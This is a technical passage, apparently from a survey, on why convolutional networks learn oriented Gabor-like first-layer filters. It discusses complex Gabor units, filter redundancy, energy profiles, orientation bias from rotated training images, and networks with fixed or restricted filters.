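The second convolutional layer of InceptionV1 is unusually easy to interpret because its filters are 1 × 1, so each unit has a single weight for each first-layer channel. Olah's group found that some of these units have positive weights for several Gabor filters at similar orientations, including filters that are opposites of each other. They called these units complex Gabors, after the complex cells of the visual cortex.

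(The name can mislead. In signal processing, as Movellan, in *Tutorial on Gabor Filters*, explains, a complex Gabor filter is one whose weights are complex numbers, which amounts to two filters with different phases. The weights in InceptionV1 are ordinary numbers.)

We can work through what such a unit does using the 5 × 5 filter from the section on labelling, whose five rows are all (1, −2, 0, 2, −1). Place it over a vertical edge that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, and move the edge one column at a time:

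| Dark columns under the filter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the filter | −5 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| The filter after the ReLU | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Its opposite after the ReLU | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Sum | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The filter alone responds to the edge at only two of the four positions, and its opposite responds at the other two. A second-layer unit that adds the two responses gives 5 at all four positions. If the edge is bright on the left instead, every output in the first row changes sign and the two middle rows swap, but the sum is still 5. The unit therefore detects a vertical edge regardless of which side is bright, and it tolerates small changes in the edge's position.

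In general,

ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) = |u|

Subtracting the two terms instead gives back u. The same opposite pair can therefore feed both a second-layer unit that ignores which side of an edge is brighter and one that depends on it.

A single pair still gives no response to stripes at some positions. As a grating slides past, u rises and falls like a cosine, so |u| drops to zero twice in each cycle. A second pair with its phase shifted by 90° responds most strongly when the first is at zero. If each pair has a peak response of 1, their sum stays between 1 and 1.41 wherever the stripes are. Four filters with the same orientation are therefore enough for a complex Gabor unit to ignore position as well as which side of an edge is brighter. Three are enough if their phases are 120° apart, because their sum after the ReLU stays between 0.87 and 1, and swapping light and dark does not change it.

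Shang and colleagues made their ImageNet network ignore the sign of early outputs by replacing the ReLU with the absolute value in the first four layers. This lowered the error from 41.81% to 41.12%. CReLU, which keeps both the size and the sign of each output, lowered it to 39.82%. The sign of early outputs seems useful, but the network could work without it in those layers.

They also compared the weights that the next layer gives to the two halves of each CReLU output. If the next layer always added the halves, the two sets of weights would be identical, and if it always subtracted one from the other, they would be exact opposites. For first-layer filters, the two sets had an average correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.17 for unrelated channels. Most pairs therefore serve more than one purpose. The spread was as large as the average, so the next layer may use some pairs almost entirely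 in one way.

### Why a repeated angle is not a wasted filter

Complex Gabor units need filters that share an orientation but differ in phase. An edge filter and a line filter at the same orientation have a cosine similarity of zero, because one is odd and the other is even. A filter and its negative have a cosine similarity of −1. Neither pair is a duplicate, even though the filters in each pair have the same orientation label.

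*Phase Harmonic Correlations and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes the ReLU as a filter on phase. A striped filter's output depends on the local strength and phase of the stripes in the image, and the ReLU keeps that output for one half of the phase cycle and sets it to zero for the other half. Strength and phase together form a two-dimensional quantity, like the two parts of a gradient, so the same minimum of four filters applies, and two opposite pairs a quarter of a cycle apart are enough. A layer could thus have four filters with the same orientation and stripe width, all of them necessary.

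Filters with the same angle can also differ in frequency. Seven rows of (−3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3) and seven rows of (1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1) both have a vertical edge in the centre, with the brighter side on the right. But the first responds to gradual shading and the second to stripes 2 pixels wide, and their similarity is −0.38.

Filters at the same angle can also differ in colour. The red-green edge filter from the section on labelling has a similarity of zero to a grey edge filter at the same angle, because the red and green products cancel. *The Shape of Events* found an average correlation of 0.55 between the colour grids in the 64 first-layer filters of a standard ResNet-34, so the grids differ enough to separate many filters that share an angle.

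A difference in position is the hardest to judge. The filters (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1) contain the same step, shifted by one pixel, but their similarity is −0.5. At a stride of 1, they are duplicates in practice, because sliding them over an image gives the same outputs one position apart. At a stride of 2, they are no longer duplicates, because each covers the positions the other skips. In the black-and-white example at the start, the filter (1, −1) missed both edges at a stride of 2 because they fell at skipped positions. The shifted copy covers those positions and gives 1, 0 and −1, so it detects both edges. Before deciding that two filters overlap, it therefore helps to slide one across the other to find their best match, and then check whether the stride would skip that position.

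Two filters with identical weights can have separate uses if their biases differ. For example, suppose u is the first filter's output before the ReLU, and the second filter's bias is lower by 1. Then ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 1) equals 1 whenever u is at least 1. The next layer can use this difference to respond equally to an edge at any contrast high enough to bring u to 1, which it can't do with either filter alone.

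### How common are real duplicates?

In their 2017 study *Reducing Duplicate Filters in Deep Neural Networks*, RoyChowdhury, Sharma and Learned-Miller looked for filters that are copies of each other. On CIFAR-10, they trained convolutional networks with 100, 500 or 1,000 first-layer filters, and also fully connected networks, in which each first-layer unit has a separate weight for every pixel. They linked any two filters whose similarity was above a threshold and counted each linked group as one filter.

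The fully connected network had many near-copies. At a threshold of 0.9, its 100 units formed 91 groups, but its 1,000 units formed only 356. In the convolutional network, near-copies were uncommon in the first layer and absent from the later convolutional layer.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues then merged the copies. If two filters have the same weights and bias, removing one and adding its next-layer weights to the other's leaves the network's output unchanged. This worked well in the fully connected network. In the convolutional network, almost no filters could be merged under strict thresholds, and looser thresholds merged filters that were different enough to reduce accuracy.

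Their grouping method can overestimate duplication among oriented filters because it can link them in a chain. Sixteen ideal edge filters spaced 22.5° apart each have a similarity of 0.92 with their neighbours. At a threshold of 0.9, all sixteen would form one group, although they cover the whole circle and include eight opposite pairs. This possible overestimate makes the low count in the convolutional layer more convincing.

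Having few copies does not mean that a set of filters has a high rank. Even if the 1,000 filters were as large as AlexNet's, with 363 weights each, at least 637 of them would be weighted sums of the others. The study also tested only for high positive similarity, so its result does not conflict with the opposite pairs in AlexNet.

Some researchers use a broader definition of redundancy, in which a filter is redundant if it is a blend of others. Thakur, Abrol and Sharma (2022), in *Does Geometric Structure in Convolutional Filter Space Provide Filter Redundancy Information?*, illustrate this by averaging a vertical and a horizontal edge filter. With the bright sides on the right and at the top, the average is

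½ × [(−1, 0, 1), (−1, 0, 1), (−1, 0, 1)] + ½ × [(1, 1, 1), (0, 0, 0), (−1, −1, −1)] = ½ × [(0, 1, 2), (−1, 0, 1), (−2, −1, 0)]

which is half of the diagonal edge filter from the section on labelling. Thakur and colleagues argue that it adds no information, and without a ReLU this is correct. With a ReLU, the next layer can't always replace it with an average. At a place where the vertical filter gives 4 and the horizontal one gives −4, the diagonal filter gives 0. After the ReLU, however, the average of the other two outputs is 2.

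Thakur and colleagues also tested their definition by removing filters from trained networks without retraining them. Removing 10% of the filters in every layer of a ResNet-50 reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.9% to 90.4% when the filters were near the centre of the set, and to 84.5% when they were near its extremes. Because the test removed filters from all layers at once, it does not show the effect of removing them from the first layer alone.

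Another approach is to compare the filters' outputs on real images. *RePr* (2018) found strong correlations between first-layer outputs in a small network, and even more overlap in the second layer. Yet the accuracy lost by removing a single first-layer filter varied widely, from about one percentage point for most filters to more than four for a few.

Output correlations also depend on the images and on the ReLU. Before the ReLU, the outputs of a filter and its exact opposite have a correlation of −1. If those outputs are normally distributed around zero, the ReLU weakens the correlation to −0.47, so someone searching for opposite pairs in the outputs could easily miss them.

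### Balance and opposition in deeper layers

Averaging all the filters in a layer is another way to study their directions. In *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025) calculated a mean kernel for each layer of several networks by averaging the layer's grids over all filters and input channels. They then measured how much each mean kernel changed under the seven rotations and reflections that map a square onto itself. A kernel that doesn't change under any of them scores 1.

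In networks trained to classify photographs, the mean kernels of the deeper layers were mostly close to symmetric. An untrained VGG-16 did not show this, so the symmetry comes from training. Layers with a stride of 2 were often exceptions. Alsallakh and colleagues attribute this to the border of zeros around the image, because at that stride the filters may reach the border on the left and top but not on the right and bottom.

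The average of a layer's filters can be symmetric even when the individual filters are not, because opposite edge filters cancel. In the invented layer of twelve filters, one edge filter at 0° and one at 90° have no opposite to cancel them, so they remain in the average, along with a round blob from the two line filters. This average scores 0.55, compared with 0.31 for a single ideal edge filter. If we remove one filter at 0° and one at 90°, all the remaining edge filters cancel and the score rises to 1, although eight of the ten remaining filters detect edges.

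Alsallakh and colleagues found less symmetry in the first layer than in later ones, but this is weak evidence against opposite pairs, which are most common in the first layer. The first layer may score lower because its average covers fewer grids. VGG-16 has 192 grids in its first layer and 4,096 in its second, so a few unmatched filters affect the first layer's average more. The score also rescales the mean kernel to a fixed energy, so a faint remainder counts as much as a strong one.

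Frija-Altarac and Toews found a different kind of opposition, between the grids inside a single filter. Frija-Altarac's master's thesis, completed under Toews in December 2025, plots the gradient directions of grids in VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet. In the first layer, where it plots every grid, the red, green and blue grids of an edge filter usually point in the same direction, so the filter responds to changes in brightness. In a few filters, some grids point in opposite directions, so those filters respond to changes in colour, for instance between yellow and blue.

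In the middle and deep layers, each filter has many more grids, one for each channel it receives. For these layers, the thesis plots only a few of the filters with the largest weights. Within each of these filters, the grids' directions tend to lie along a single line, some pointing one way and the rest the opposite way. Because this bipolar pattern comes from deeper layers, it doesn't show that the first layer consists of opposite pairs. Nor does it show that the first layer has only a few angles, since each filter can have its own line.

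The thesis also compares the dominant angle of each first-layer filter in VGG-16 with the angles of the second-layer grids that process its output. In an untrained network the differences are spread evenly, but after training they cluster around 0° and 180°. Opposite pairs could contribute to this pattern, because a second-layer filter that subtracts the output of one filter in a pair from the output of the other would have grids pointing in opposite directions. The thesis does not test this explanation.

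## Why training produces oriented filters, and what sets their angles

Training might produce a filter at 30° because of the images, the task, the architecture or chance. The images explain much of why first-layer filters are oriented, but there is much less evidence about what sets each filter's angle. Rotating the training photographs rotates a network's preferred orientations, but researchers have shown this most clearly in the middle and deep layers.

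### How a training step changes a filter

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight a little in whichever direction reduces the network's error. For a first-layer filter w, each step has a simple form:

change in w = −η × sum over positions of d(p) × patch(p)

Here patch(p) is the block of pixels under the filter at position p, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The term d(p) is the rate at which the error would rise if the filter's output at p rose. If a larger output would reduce the error, d(p) is negative, and the step adds a little of that patch to the filter. Where the ReLU has set the output to zero, d(p) is zero and the patch does not change the filter.

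A trained filter is therefore its random starting weights plus a weighted sum of patches from the training images, apart from any weight decay. Properties that most patches share should affect the filter. In *Scratching the Surface*, Jorgenson, Heine and colleagues (2026) found that the first-layer filters of several standard convolutional networks reflected how sharp, noisy and colourful the training images were.

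Orientation is not among the properties they list, but the same reasoning could apply to it. A set of images with few horizontal edges has few patches that training can use to build a horizontal edge filter. However, the values of d(p) also depend on the later layers and the task, so counting edges in the images is not enough to predict the filters.

### Oriented filters without labels

Natural images can produce oriented filters without any task at all. In 1996 Olshausen and Field introduced sparse coding, which describes each image patch as a weighted sum of learned patterns. The method chooses the patterns and their weights a₁, a₂, … to minimise

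squared error of the description + penalty × (S(a₁) + S(a₂) + …)

where S is a function, such as the absolute value, that makes it cheaper to use a few large weights than many small ones. With photographs of natural scenes, the learned patterns were localised and oriented, like the simple cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found in cats. A year later, Bell and Sejnowski obtained edge filters from natural scenes with independent component analysis, by making the filters' outputs as statistically independent as possible.

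To see why the penalty matters, suppose two edge filters give the outputs (4, 0), (0, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0) at four positions, so that at most one filter responds at a time. Replacing the filters with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, changes the outputs to (2.83, 2.83), (0, 0), (2.83, −2.83) and (0, 0). The squares add up to 32 in both cases, so a method based only on squared outputs cannot distinguish the two sets of filters. The absolute values add up to 8 for the original filters and 11.3 for the mixtures, so sparse coding selects the originals.

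Edge filters suit a sparse code because most small patches of a photograph are nearly uniform, and the others often contain a single edge. The method has no preferred angle, so if some orientations are more common among its filters, the cause must be the images, the shape of the patches or chance.

More recent models follow similar principles. In *Spatio-Temporally Efficient Coding Assigns Functions to Hierarchical Structures of the Visual System*, a model that learned to represent natural scenes efficiently had Gabor-like units in its lower level and more complex units above. The training method also affects what the filters detect. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) trained AlexNet without human labels, and most of the network's first-layer filters captured only colour. When the images first passed through Sobel filters, the learned filters acted as edge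 detectors.

The Sobel result is weak evidence that training produced the edge detection, because a Sobel filter already detects edges. Even a learned filter with a single non-zero weight, applied to Sobel output, would detect edges in the original image. The colour result is more informative, because it shows that training on natural photographs does not guarantee a layer full of oriented filters.

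Sparse coding shows that oriented filters suit natural images, but it does not describe how an ordinary classifier learns them, because such a classifier has no sparsity penalty.

### The argument from convolution

Hadji and Wildes propose that oriented filters come from the structure of the network instead of the images. Their argument starts from a property of waves. Take the wave

1 0 −1 0 1 0 −1 0 …

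and apply the filter (1, −1). The result is

1 1 −1 −1 1 1 −1 …

which is another wave with the same period of 4 pixels, shifted by half a pixel and √2 times as strong. Every filter has this effect on every wave, changing only its strength and position. An edge such as 0 0 1 1, by contrast, becomes 0 −1 0, which has a different shape. In mathematical terms, complex waves are the eigenfunctions of convolution.

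A wave covers the whole image, but a filter covers only a small window. Fading the wave out towards the window's edges gives a Gabor function. Hadji and Wildes argue that such functions are the natural way for a convolutional layer to represent any input locally, whatever the images or the learning algorithm. If they are right, oriented filters should appear in every convolutional layer, not only the first.

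To test this, they fitted Gabor functions to the filters in every layer of AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. In AlexNet, 95% of the fitting errors were below 0.15 in the first layer and below 0.04 in each later layer. The other two networks also had their largest errors in the first layer. However, such errors also shrink when the weights or the filters are small (see the section on labelling), and many of the later filters are only 3 × 3.

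The mathematics also does not explain why training produces striped filters, because waves keep their shape through every convolution, even one with random weights. Hadji and Wildes fill in the explanation by saying that training makes the filters span as much of the input as possible. But random filters can also span every possible patch, as explained in the section on steering, and the usual training error does not reward a filter for resembling a wave.

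Hadji and Wildes also cite networks that Ralph Linsker built in 1986, which developed oriented filters from random noise through Hebbian learning, a rule that strengthens connections between units that are active together. This shows that oriented filters do not require photographs, but it is weak evidence about what a first layer would learn from independent random pixels. Hadji and Wildes note that strongly oriented structure in such networks tends to begin after the first layer. By then the input is no longer pure noise, because overlapping windows share pixels and so give neighbouring units similar outputs.

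Even if the argument is right, it does not explain the filters' angles, because a wave at 30° has the same mathematical property as a wave at 0°. Hadji and Wildes say only that the number of filters limits how finely a layer can sample the possible waves.

### The energy profile

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, offer an explanation that makes numerical predictions. They measure how sensitive a whole layer is to different patterns, not the shape of any one filter. Principal component analysis of the training patches provides the patterns u₁, u₂, …. For photographs these range from smooth patches of low spatial frequency to fine, high-frequency ones. The layer's energy profile is the list of numbers e₁, e₂, … given by

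eᵢ² = (1/K) × [(w₁ · uᵢ)² + (w₂ · uᵢ)² + … + (w_K · uᵢ)²]

where K is the number of filters and the dot means multiplying matching weights and adding the products. A 3 × 3 colour filter has 27 weights, so its layer has a profile of 27 numbers.

Random starting weights give a roughly flat profile. After training, the layer is most sensitive to intermediate frequencies and less sensitive to very low and very high ones. Chowers and Weiss compared the profiles of different networks by calculating the correlation between them:

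| Images | Different random seeds | VGG-11 and ResNet-18 | True and random labels | Trained and starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.90 | −0.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.91 | −0.04 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 | −0.18 |

Most surprisingly, networks trained on random labels still learned nearly the same profile. They had to memorise arbitrary labels, so no set of features should have been especially useful for recognising the classes. Chowers and Weiss also found that deep networks performed about as well with a frozen random first layer, so the profile is not necessary for good performance.

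Networks trained on different kinds of images also seem to learn similar filters. *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks* (2020) found that a network trained from scratch on artworks seemed to have the same kind of low-level filters as one trained on ImageNet. The paper based this on visualisations, not measurements.

### A formula for the profile

To explain the profile, Chowers and Weiss studied a much simpler network. It has one layer of filters and no ReLU, and it adds up the filters' outputs averaged over the whole image. Let λᵢ² be the average squared output of the pattern uᵢ on the training patches, so that λᵢ is large for patterns that vary a lot from patch to patch. After t training steps, and apart from a small remainder left by the starting weights,

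eᵢ = c × |1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ| / λᵢ

where c is the same for every pattern. The formula assumes that different patches in an image are uncorrelated with each other and that the labels are uncorrelated with each pattern's strength. The labels drop out because, in a finite set of images, they still correlate slightly with each pattern by chance, and the size of these chance correlations is proportional to λᵢ.

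Taking η as 0.01 and c as 1, the formula gives these values for three patterns:

| λ | After 1 step | After 50 steps | After very many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (low frequency) | 0.080 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 (intermediate) | 0.020 | 0.435 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 (high frequency) | 0.005 | 0.235 | 2.000 |

At first the layer is most sensitive to the strongest patterns in the images. The sensitivity then shifts towards weaker ones, and after 50 steps it peaks at the intermediate frequency, as in real networks. Eventually it becomes proportional to 1/λᵢ, which makes all the patterns equally strong in the output. This effect, called whitening, removes the correlation between outputs at different positions.

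In real networks, the trained first layer removes only part of the correlation between pixels. Pixels 10 apart have a correlation above 0.5 in the original images. Random filters leave it about the same, but a trained first layer reduces it to about 0.2.

The formula's correlation with the profiles of real networks, which do have a ReLU, averaged 0.90 for ImageNet, 0.94 for CIFAR-10 and 0.96 for CelebA. Chowers and Weiss chose the number of steps t that gave the best fit, so a peak in the right place is partly due to fitting. Two other experiments are stronger evidence. In one, they sorted CIFAR-10 images into ten new classes by the strength of a single pattern, which breaks the assumption about labels. As expected, the correlation between profiles for true and random labels then fell to about zero. In the other, they amplified one pattern in every patch, and the formula still matched the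 new profile.

### Why the profile cannot fix an angle

The energy profile leaves the individual filters almost completely undetermined. Mixing the filters with an orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation or reflection in a space with one axis per filter, does not change it. To see why, write the filters as the rows of a matrix W. The profile depends only on the length of the vector Wuᵢ, and an orthogonal matrix Q leaves lengths unchanged:

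|QWuᵢ| = |Wuᵢ|

Suppose a layer has four ideal first-derivative edge filters, two with direction 0° and two with direction 90°. Replacing one filter of each kind with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2 (and with the sign of the difference reversed), gives the layer directions of 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. The layer's energy profile stays the same, even though it now has four evenly spaced orientations instead of two.

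Mixing can also hide orientation completely. A random orthogonal mixture of many edge, line and colour filters looks like smooth coloured noise, but it keeps the profile of the originals. Two networks whose profiles have a correlation of 0.99 therefore share a distribution of sensitivity over patterns, but their filters may have different angles or no orientation at all.

The simplified network is an extreme example. Because it only adds up the filters' outputs, every training step changes every filter in the same way. If the starting weights are small, all the filters end up nearly identical. The formula can match the profile of a real layer even though the network it describes would have only one kind of filter.

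In a real network, the ReLU makes the choice of mixture matter. Without it, the next layer could undo any orthogonal mixing by adjusting its weights. The ReLU acts on each filter's output separately, so a mixed set of filters gives the next layer different information. Training could therefore favour oriented filters over their mixtures, as the penalty does in sparse coding. But the formula has no ReLU, so it cannot show which mixture training would favour.

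### The same photographs with a different target

*The Shape of Events* suggests that the training target may still matter to the first layer, even if random labels barely change the profile. In the study, versions of ResNet-34 were trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but part or all of the target came from the predictions of a network trained on data from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness.

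| Training target | Correlation between colour grids | Correlation between adjacent weights | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.549 | 0.391 | 73.9% |
| Labels and event network | 0.544 | 0.398 | 69.7% |
| Event network only | 0.747 | 0.575 | 53.5% |

The version in the last row has the unusually smooth filters described in the section on surveys, and its colour grids were also more alike. Smoother filters have more of their energy at low frequencies, so the energy profile probably changed too.

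The study attributes the smoothness to the emphasis on edges in event data. But the network with the smoothest filters also trained on photographs without random alterations, while the other two trained partly on randomly cropped and flipped copies. The study argues that this difference could not explain the smoothness by itself, but it relies on reasoning rather than a separate training run. Slower learning might also explain the smoothness, since the accuracy was low and the formula above predicts more energy at low frequencies early in training.

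Neither correlation measures angles, but the study also compares individual filters by matching each one to the most similar filter in another version of the network. In the first layer, these matches had an average similarity of 0.53 to 0.58, depending on the pair of networks. Random filters of this size would typically reach about 0.19, or higher if they were smooth. Two ideal edge filters with a similarity of 0.55 are 57° apart, so the networks had related filters but not the same set.

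### Turning the training photographs

Rotating the training images is the most direct way to test whether they set the filters' angles. Photographs contain more horizontal and vertical edges than diagonal ones, and people and many animals distinguish small changes of angle best near horizontal and vertical. Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience*, asked whether training images alone could cause such a bias.

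Four VGG-16 networks were trained on each of three versions of ImageNet: upright, rotated by 22.5° and rotated by 45°, both anticlockwise. Each version had about 1.3 million images. A circular mask faded every image to grey towards its border, so that the straight sides of the picture could not add horizontal and vertical edges. Training also left out the usual random left–right flips, which would have mirrored the angles.

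To test the networks, they filtered photographs so that each contained a narrow range of orientations, in steps of 1°. They measured each unit's preferred orientation and also the layer's Fisher information, which shows how well the layer's outputs distinguish small changes of angle. For one unit, this is

Fisher information = (slope of the tuning curve)² / variance of the response

and they added the values for all the units in a layer.

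In the deep layers, the preferred orientations turned with the images. Networks trained on upright images had the most units near vertical and horizontal (0° and 90° in the paper, which measures angles clockwise from vertical). Training on images rotated by 22.5° moved the peaks about 22.5° anticlockwise, to around 67.5° and 157.5°, and training on images rotated by 45° moved them to the two diagonals. Units tuned to the most common orientations also tended to have the narrowest tuning. VGG-16 can therefore learn to prefer other orientations, so a cardinal preference is not built into its architecture.

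Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, found a similar effect with a different test, which measured how much each layer's output changed when a Gabor pattern turned slightly. VGG-16, ResNet-18 and vision transformers trained on ImageNet were all most sensitive near the cardinal orientations, especially in deeper layers. Networks with random weights did not show this effect, and shuffling the trained weights removed it. Training on images rotated by 45° reduced sensitivity at the cardinal orientations and increased it at the diagonals.

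Their explanation is that gradient descent learns common features first. In a linear network trained to reproduce its input, sensitivity to a pattern grows faster if the pattern varies more across the images. If training stops before the network has fully learned every pattern, it remains more sensitive to the common ones. This resembles the early stage of training in Chowers and Weiss's formula, when sensitivity is highest for the strongest patterns. Neither calculation deals directly with orientation or with a ReLU.

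### What this implies for the first layer

Henderson and Serences found little orientation bias in the early layers. Networks trained on upright images showed consistently more bias than untrained networks only from the fifth convolutional layer onwards. The same was true of networks trained on images rotated by 45°, and with images rotated by 22.5° the difference appeared slightly earlier. In the first layer of a standard pretrained VGG-16, Fisher information was nearly flat across orientations.

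The first layer's preferred orientations had peaks at seemingly random angles, as expected for a layer with few filters. VGG-16 has 64 first-layer filters, and each is repeated at every position in the image, so thousands of units share each filter's preferred orientation. A histogram of units therefore has a spike for each filter and contains at most 64 independent angles.

The layer as a whole covered the orientations smoothly. When Henderson and Serences averaged its outputs for each orientation and applied principal component analysis, two components accounted for most of the variation. One varied with orientation like a sine and the other like a cosine, so the average outputs formed roughly a circle. Filters with irregularly spaced angles can represent orientation evenly because 3 × 3 filters are broadly tuned and their responses overlap.

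Later layers could also create a bias toward horizontal and vertical lines by combining the first layer's outputs unequally, so a network that distinguishes nearly vertical lines unusually well doesn't necessarily have extra vertical filters in its first layer.

However, when Henderson and Serences ran a second test, showing the pretrained network fine gratings with stripes repeating every 4 pixels, a relatively large share of first-layer units responded most strongly to horizontal or vertical stripes. They suggest that their main test did not show this because its images contained mostly coarse patterns, to which small filters respond weakly.

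The grid may have exaggerated the result of the second test. A plain 3 × 3 slope has weights x cos a + y sin a, where a is its direction. For a grating that repeats every 4 pixels, the strongest response is 25% higher when a is 0° than when it is 45°, although the two filters have the same energy. The higher response near the axes shifts the measured preferences towards them. A slope with direction 20° responds most strongly to such a grating at 7°, and one with direction 40° responds most strongly at 22°. If slopes pointed evenly in all directions, about 59% of them would appear to lie within 10° of horizontal or vertical, although only 22% would.

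Trained filters are not all plain slopes, so this calculation does not show how much of the first-layer peak is real. Labelling the weights directly, or repeating the grating test with an untrained network, would help separate the two effects. Henderson and Serences describe the grating result only for the upright pretrained network. Running the same test on the networks trained with rotated images would show whether the first-layer peak rotates with the training images.

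A smaller network provides more direct evidence. Rideaux and Welchman (2020), in *But Still It Moves*, trained networks with a single convolutional layer to judge the speed and direction of moving photographs. The layer had 128 filters, each covering 6 × 6 pixels and six video frames. The training set contained equal numbers of movements in eight directions, so the movement itself could not favour the cardinal directions. They also avoided speeds that would move an image by a whole number of pixels, because those speeds would have made horizontal and vertical movement look different on the grid.

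For comparison, they trained other networks on the same photographs rotated by 45°, on round dots, and on dots stretched along either the cardinal or the diagonal axes. They concluded that the uneven distribution of orientations in natural images is enough to explain a preference for horizontal and vertical movement. A grating appears to move at right angles to its stripes, so the result is also relevant to the filters' orientations. However, the test used only eight directions of movement, which is enough to detect a preference for cardinal over diagonal directions but too few to measure how the angles were spaced. Filters that learn to detect movement may also differ from those of an ordinary image classifier.

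### Images and the pixel grid

Rotating the training photographs changes the scene but leaves the pixel grid, the square filters and the rest of the architecture in place. Benjamin and colleagues trained networks on images rotated by 45° and found that some of the networks' orientation preference turned with the images, so that part must come from the images. The networks also kept some extra sensitivity at the cardinal orientations (0° and 90°), which must come from something else.

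They traced part of this to overlapping pooling, which AlexNet uses. Pooling combines the outputs in a small square window, and when the windows overlap, some positions on the grid count more than once. This alone produced a significant cardinal sensitivity. Henderson and Serences found a weak cardinal bias in the deepest layers of untrained networks, less than a fifth as large as in the pretrained network, but no excess of units preferring cardinal orientations. Pooling comes after the first convolutional layer, so it cannot directly change how the first filters respond, but it could affect them during training through d(p).

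Colour is a useful check because hue has no connection with the pixel grid. Benjamin and colleagues shifted every hue in ImageNet by 90° and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. The network's sensitivity to hue shifted accordingly. This supports the idea that networks become more sensitive to features that are common in their training data, regardless of pixel geometry.

The grid can influence the first layer even when the images have no preferred orientation. Consider two 3 × 3 patterns. The first has rows (0, −1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 0), and distinguishes horizontal lines from vertical ones. The second has rows (−1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, −1), and distinguishes the two diagonals. Suppose the correlation between two pixels depends only on the distance between them, and equals 0.9 to the power of that distance. If the pixels have a variance of 1 and both patterns are scaled to the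 same energy, the variances of their outputs are

first pattern: 1 + 0.9² − 2 × 0.9^√2 = 0.087

second pattern: 1 + 0.9^(2√2) − 2 × 0.9² = 0.122

The diagonal pattern varies 41% more than the other because its pixels are at the corners, where they are further apart and so less alike. Under Chowers and Weiss's formula, the layer is 19% more sensitive to the diagonal pattern early in training, but 19% more sensitive to the other pattern after very many steps. Whether the grid favours cardinal or diagonal orientations can therefore depend on how long training lasts.

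Plain slopes do not have this problem because, with the same images, their variance is equal in every direction. The grid therefore does not bias edge filters of this kind toward any direction, though line filters on the same grid may still be biased toward some orientations.

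## What happens when the filters are fixed, replaced or restricted

Researchers can test how much a network depends on its learned filters by fixing, replacing or restricting them. The mildest experiments fix or constrain a single layer, and the most severe build every layer from the same few shapes. Most of these networks lost little accuracy. This is good evidence about which filters a network can work with, but weak evidence about which filters unrestricted training produces.

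### A random first layer

In 2022, Chowers and Weiss gave the first layer of several VGG networks random weights, froze it, and trained the other layers on CIFAR-10. They compared the results with those of the same networks trained with nothing frozen. Freezing the first layer made a visible difference in shallow networks, but the gap shrank in deeper ones until the loss and accuracy curves were almost indistinguishable. The paper plots the curves but does not list the final accuracies.

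Random filters work here partly because they lose very little of the image. A 3 × 3 colour patch has only 27 values, so 64 random filters are more than enough for their weighted sums to include an edge filter at every angle. The layer also turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 65,536 outputs, about 21 times as many.

The ReLU complicates the weighted sums but does not prevent them, because

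ReLU(u) = u/2 + |u|/2

Suppose the next layer multiplies the outputs of the random filters by weights a₁, a₂, … and adds them. Without biases, the total is

½ (a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …) + ½ (a₁|u₁| + a₂|u₂| + …)

The first half is the output, at half strength, of a single combined filter, which can be any edge filter. The second half is unwanted and stays the same when the patch changes sign. If there are many filters, the next layer's weights can be set to keep the second half small, and later layers can remove more of it.

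This fits Chowers and Weiss's explanation that the later layers learn different weights to compensate. It also fits the effect of depth, since a shallow network has fewer later layers to compensate with.

They add that random filters reach an equally low training loss, so a search that used only that loss, such as a genetic algorithm, would not tend toward the usual energy profile.

The result may not carry over to larger filters. A 7 × 7 colour filter has 147 weights, so a first layer with 64 random filters of this size cannot span every patch. On average, weighted sums of these filters capture 44% (64/147) of the energy of any given edge filter. Later layers might recover the rest from overlapping windows, but the CIFAR-10 experiment did not test this.

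### Gabor filters in place of learned ones

*Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sarwar, Panda and Roy, 2017) replaced some of a network's learned filters with fixed Gabor filters at evenly spaced angles. On faces, handwritten characters and CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0 to 3% lower than with ordinary networks, and training used less energy. Learned angles therefore gave at most a small advantage, but the remaining filters were still learned and could have covered any missing angles.

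GaborNet, the 2019 network whose starting angles appear in the first section, restricts its first-layer filters less strictly. They must remain Gabor functions, but training can change their angles, widths and phases. Alekseev and Bobe reported that it outperformed ordinary convolutional networks on several datasets. Because the angles could change, this result supports the Gabor shape but not any particular set of angles.

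Fixed filters may even help when the test images differ from the training images. In *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation*, Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2021) added fixed banks of Gabor filters to standard networks. These networks tolerated noise better than networks that had learned all their filters, and their accuracy on new kinds of test image was around 20 to 35% higher.

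All three studies compare Gabor filters with unconstrained ones, so they test several things at once, including smoothness, stripe width and orientation. Comparing two fixed filter banks, one with evenly spaced orientations and one with only horizontal and vertical filters, would isolate the effect of orientation.

### Three components per filter

Frija-Altarac and Toews restricted the filters in every layer, not just the first. Their 2025 paper writes each 3 × 3 filter as a weighted sum of nine fixed patterns, the components of the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. The three with the lowest frequencies are a constant and two slopes:

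- constant: three rows of (1, 1, 1)
- horizontal slope: three rows of (−1, 0, 1)
- vertical slope: the rows (1, 1, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, −1)

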